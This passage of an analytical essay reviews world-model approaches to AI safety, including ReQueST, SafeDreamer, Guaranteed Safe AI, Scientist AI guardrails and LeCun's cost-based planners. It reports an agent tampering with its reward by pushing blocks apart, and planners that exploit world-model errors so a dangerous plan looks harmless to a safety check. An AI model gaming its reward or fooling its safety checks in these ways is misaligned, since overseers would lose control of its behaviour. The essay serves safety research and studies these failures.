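R2D2, the Atari agent that MuZero had outperformed, learned to eat all three apples when the researchers gave it the true rewards. But even in the best case, it fell off the edge more than 900 times before it learned not to. The ReQueST agent ate two apples on average, compared with one for an agent that moved at random. Its training involved 3 to 20 times fewer accidents than R2D2's, and all of them were mistakes contractors made while recording. The agent was about as safe when the researchers removed the recordings that contained accidents, so it did not need to see people fall to avoid falling.

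Another version of the arena tested whether agents would tamper with their rewards. The distance between two blocks on the floor determined R2D2's reward, and R2D2 learned to push the blocks apart instead of collecting apples. The ReQueST agent took its reward from the contractors' judgements, which marked going near the blocks as bad, and it was the only agent that could do the task. This experiment is closer than the cliff experiment to what alignment researchers fear, an agent that takes control of its own reward.

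The method has clear limits. It took 160 hours of exploration to model one small arena, and a real kitchen would presumably take far more. Some tasks also give little warning of danger. A robot holding a porcelain cup above a stone floor goes from safe to unsafe the moment it opens its gripper. Rahtz and colleagues also assumed that people can recognise unsafe behaviour, but acknowledged that future AI systems might tamper in ways that people can't recognise. Predicting unsafe behaviour doesn't help if the person watching the prediction doesn't recognise it.

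### Putting a limit on predicted harm

Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, changed DreamerV3 so that its world model predicts costs as well as rewards. In their tests, simulated robots had to do tasks such as reaching a target, and collisions counted as costs. One version of SafeDreamer trains the policy to maximise roughly

reward − w · (cost − limit)

where the weight w rises while costs are above the limit and falls when they are below it. Suppose the limit is 2. A fast route earns a reward of 20 at a cost of 10, and a careful route earns 12 at a cost of 1. With w at 0.5, the totals are 16 and 12.5, so the fast route wins. If w rises to 2, they become 4 and 14, and the careful route wins.

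Another version plans before it acts. It predicts many sequences of actions. If enough of them stay below the cost limit, it looks for the highest reward among those. Otherwise it looks for the lowest cost.

On five tasks in which the robots saw only images, SafeDreamer earned about as much reward as an earlier safe agent with a world model, and its measured safety violations were 94.3% lower. The similar reward matters because a robot can avoid nearly every collision by standing still. Safety improved a great deal with little change in ability, so SafeDreamer looks like a safety method with little capabilities externality.

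SafeDreamer still learns from its own experience, so it may have to bump into things before it can predict the harm of doing so. How well it reduced safety violations also depended heavily on the quality of the world model. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) applies the approach to self-driving cars. It also adds safety estimates to DreamerV3's predictions, but it learns from a fixed set of recordings instead of live practice. Both systems address accidents that someone can define in advance, such as collisions, but do little about an agent with the wrong goals.

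### Checking AI systems against a world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking AI systems with a safety specification, a world model and a verifier. The *safety specification* states mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable. The *world model* describes how the AI system's actions will affect the world. The *verifier* then proves that the effects will stay within the specification, or puts an upper limit on the probability that they won't. For a self-driving car, the specification might include traffic rules, and the world model would cover other road users and the weather.

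A proof of this kind is only as good as the world model. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ

With an error rate of one in 1,000, this guarantees about 90% safety over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models by how much safety they could provide, from level 0 (no world model) to level 5 (a specification that holds in every possible world, so no model is needed). A trained simulator that nobody can interpret is at level 1, and Dreamer's world model presumably belongs there. At level 3, human experts have checked the whole model. Improving Dreamer agents therefore does little to advance this proposal, which most needs a model that people can inspect.

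One objection is that the world is too complicated to model this accurately. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the most worrying AI systems are those that could reliably carry out complicated plans, and if the world is predictable enough for such plans to work, sufficiently accurate models must be possible. This is a good answer to the claim that such models can't exist, but an AI system could have an accurate model in its weights long before people have one they can read.

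They also concede that a readable and highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself be artificial general intelligence. To avoid needing such a model, they suggest listing a range of things each person might do and proving that the system is safe in every case. Widening that range makes it harder to prove that any useful action is safe.

The verifier looks more realistic than it did in 2024 because AI systems have become much better at writing formal proofs. The specification and the world model remain obstacles, and nobody can prove that a definition of harm includes everything people care about.

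### An AI system that predicts but does not act

Yoshua Bengio, a co-author of that proposal, has also led work on Scientist AI, a system that would make predictions without pursuing goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a world model that would generate theories to explain the available data, and an inference machine that would use those theories to answer questions. Scientist AI could serve as a guardrail for an AI agent by estimating the probability that a proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if the probability is too high.

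Scientist AI would average over all plausible theories instead of settling on one. Suppose two theories explain the data equally well, but one predicts that an action is harmless and the other predicts a 20% chance that it causes a disaster. Ordinary training can produce a model that relies entirely on the first theory and predicts no risk. Scientist AI would estimate the risk at 10%, and a guardrail with a limit of 1% would block the action.

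Bengio and colleagues also argue that this approach could be more capable. They expect a system with a world model to need much less real data, because it is often simpler to describe how something works than to answer every question about it. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, for example, but playing well takes a large neural network, which can train on games generated from the rules. They also hope that Scientist AI will greatly speed up scientific research. If they are right, developers who don't share their concerns will have good reason to copy the method.

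Someone could also turn Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal and then carrying out the answers. Bengio and colleagues suggest using another copy of Scientist AI as a guardrail to block dangerous questions and answers. This works only if the operator leaves the guardrail on, and the researchers accept that laws and international treaties would also be necessary. In 2025 the technical plan was at an early stage, and the proposed methods had been used only on small theories in specialised areas.

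### LeCun's built-in objectives

Yann LeCun, who used to lead fundamental AI research at Meta, makes a broader claim for world models. In slides for a Harvard talk, LeCun (2024) wrote that AI systems should be controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning". In a Paris talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he said that language models depend on fine-tuning for control and safety.

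In LeCun's design, an agent uses a world model to predict the results of possible actions. Built-in cost functions score the results, and the agent chooses the plan with the lowest total cost. The design is appealing because an agent that assigns a high enough cost to injuring people would reject any plan that it predicted would injure someone, whereas fine-tuning only makes harmful behaviour less likely.

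LeCun has since left Meta and founded a company in Paris to pursue these ideas, according to *From language models to world models* by CNIL, France's data protection authority. AI Agent Knowledge Base's *Yann LeCun AMI Labs* reports that the company, AMI Labs, raised $1.03 billion in March 2026. Its website promises systems that are "controllable and safe" but describes its main goal as building systems that understand the real world, so it would be hard to argue that safety is the main reason for the research.

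Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, regards agents of this general kind as a central danger. He has argued that the built-in costs in LeCun's design would have to make the agent kind and controllable, and that nobody knows how to write costs that do so. Defining a cost for disregarding what people want is much harder than defining one for a low battery, which can be based on a sensor reading. The same difficulty led Christiano to learn rewards from people. A reply to Byrnes, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests changes to the design that might solve the problem.

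Byrnes has the stronger argument. LeCun is right that a planner with a good cost function would be easier to control than a model that has only learned to avoid certain answers. But if the cost function leaves something out, a better planner is more likely to find a plan that exploits the omission.

### Plans that work only in the model

A planner can also exploit mistakes in its world model. Suppose a model wrongly predicts an excellent result for one useless plan in every 1,000. Ten random plans will probably include none of these. A planner that compares 10,000 plans will find about ten, and may well rank them above every plan that would work. Comparing more plans makes this worse because it exposes the planner to more of the model's mistakes.

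This happened to the *Doom* agent that learned to stop predicted monsters from firing. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) quotes Ha and Schmidhuber's explanation that such an agent tends to seek out situations unlike the model's training data, where the predictions are wrong. Bengio and colleagues call the imaginary rewards "false treasures", and averaging over many theories is partly meant to prevent them. This kind of error loses the agent some points in a game, but in a safety check it could make a dangerous plan look harmless, and the planner would favor that plan if its predicted reward were also high.

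A world model doesn't necessarily show people what an agent expects. Dreamer's trained policy doesn't make a plan that people could inspect, and the states in MuZero's plans don't have to contain a picture of anything. People can see the predicted behaviour in ReQueST because its designers built it to produce images for people to judge.

*World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need*, a forum post, argues that researchers should try to make world models fully readable. They could then use concepts they found there, such as human values, to set an AI system's goals, or discard everything but the world model and train a new policy on it. The post predicts that a world model will be easier to read than the rest of a network, because many other parts of the system must use it and would therefore need its format to be consistent.

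The post admits that the evidence from existing language models is mixed. After researchers edited one model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, it described the tower as being in Rome but didn't mention the tower when writing about Rome. The model evidently didn't store its knowledge about Rome in a single place that researchers could edit.

### Shane Legg's AGI team

DeepMind's "AGI team", which Ngo describes in *What just happened?*, is the nearest thing this kind of research has to a safety-motivated origin. Legg had given talks about the dangers of AGI before he co-founded DeepMind. When Ngo arrived in 2018, Legg had recently started both the technical AGI safety team and the secretive AGI team, which some of Ngo's friends called the "danger team". The AGI team trained agents to control characters in simulated worlds, including the huge game world Gaia.

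This shows that someone worried about AGI also founded a team that tried to build it. But Ngo attributes the choice of simulated worlds to a belief that an AI system would need some kind of body to become generally intelligent. That belief is about how to make AI capable, and Ngo doesn't report any safety reason for the choice.

Gaia was an environment for agents to live in, like a video game, rather than a world model in the sense used here. An agent can learn in such an environment without learning to predict it. Ngo doesn't think anything came of the project. He was on the neighbouring safety team, not the AGI team itself, and he qualifies parts of his account as his recollection.

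The safety team also worked in simulated worlds. In 2019 Leike, Miljan Martic and Ngo used imitation and human feedback to train characters to follow written instructions, and a larger group at DeepMind later did similar work. If safety researchers influenced this area, they probably did so by bringing human feedback into simulated worlds. There is no sign that they introduced the idea of learning to predict those worlds.

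### Borrowing a method and originating one

Safety researchers working on world models have mostly borrowed methods that others developed to make AI more capable, rather than originating methods that others then used for that purpose. Reddy and colleagues trained their world model for the racing game with Ha and Schmidhuber's method, and Huang and colleagues built SafeDreamer on DreamerV3.

The dates are also consistent with safety research having borrowed world models from capabilities research, since the idea was 29 years old when ReQueST appeared. If no safety researcher had ever worked on world models, Dreamer and MuZero would probably perform about as well as they do.

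Influence may also have run the other way, from ReQueST to Dreamer. Dreamer 4, like the apple-collecting agent, learned a world model from recordings of people and used its predictions before acting in the real game. But Ha and Schmidhuber had already trained an agent entirely on predictions in 2018, so the resemblance is weak evidence that Dreamer's designers drew on ReQueST.

Human feedback also had roots outside AI safety, but safety researchers then developed it into a standard way to train language models. Nobody whose stated aim was safety seems to have done anything comparable for world models.

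That could change if a project like Scientist AI succeeds. Its designers want world models that estimate their own uncertainty, so that a guardrail can rely on them. The same improvement would help an ordinary planner avoid pursuing rewards that the model predicts by mistake, making it better at reaching whatever goal its developer gave it.
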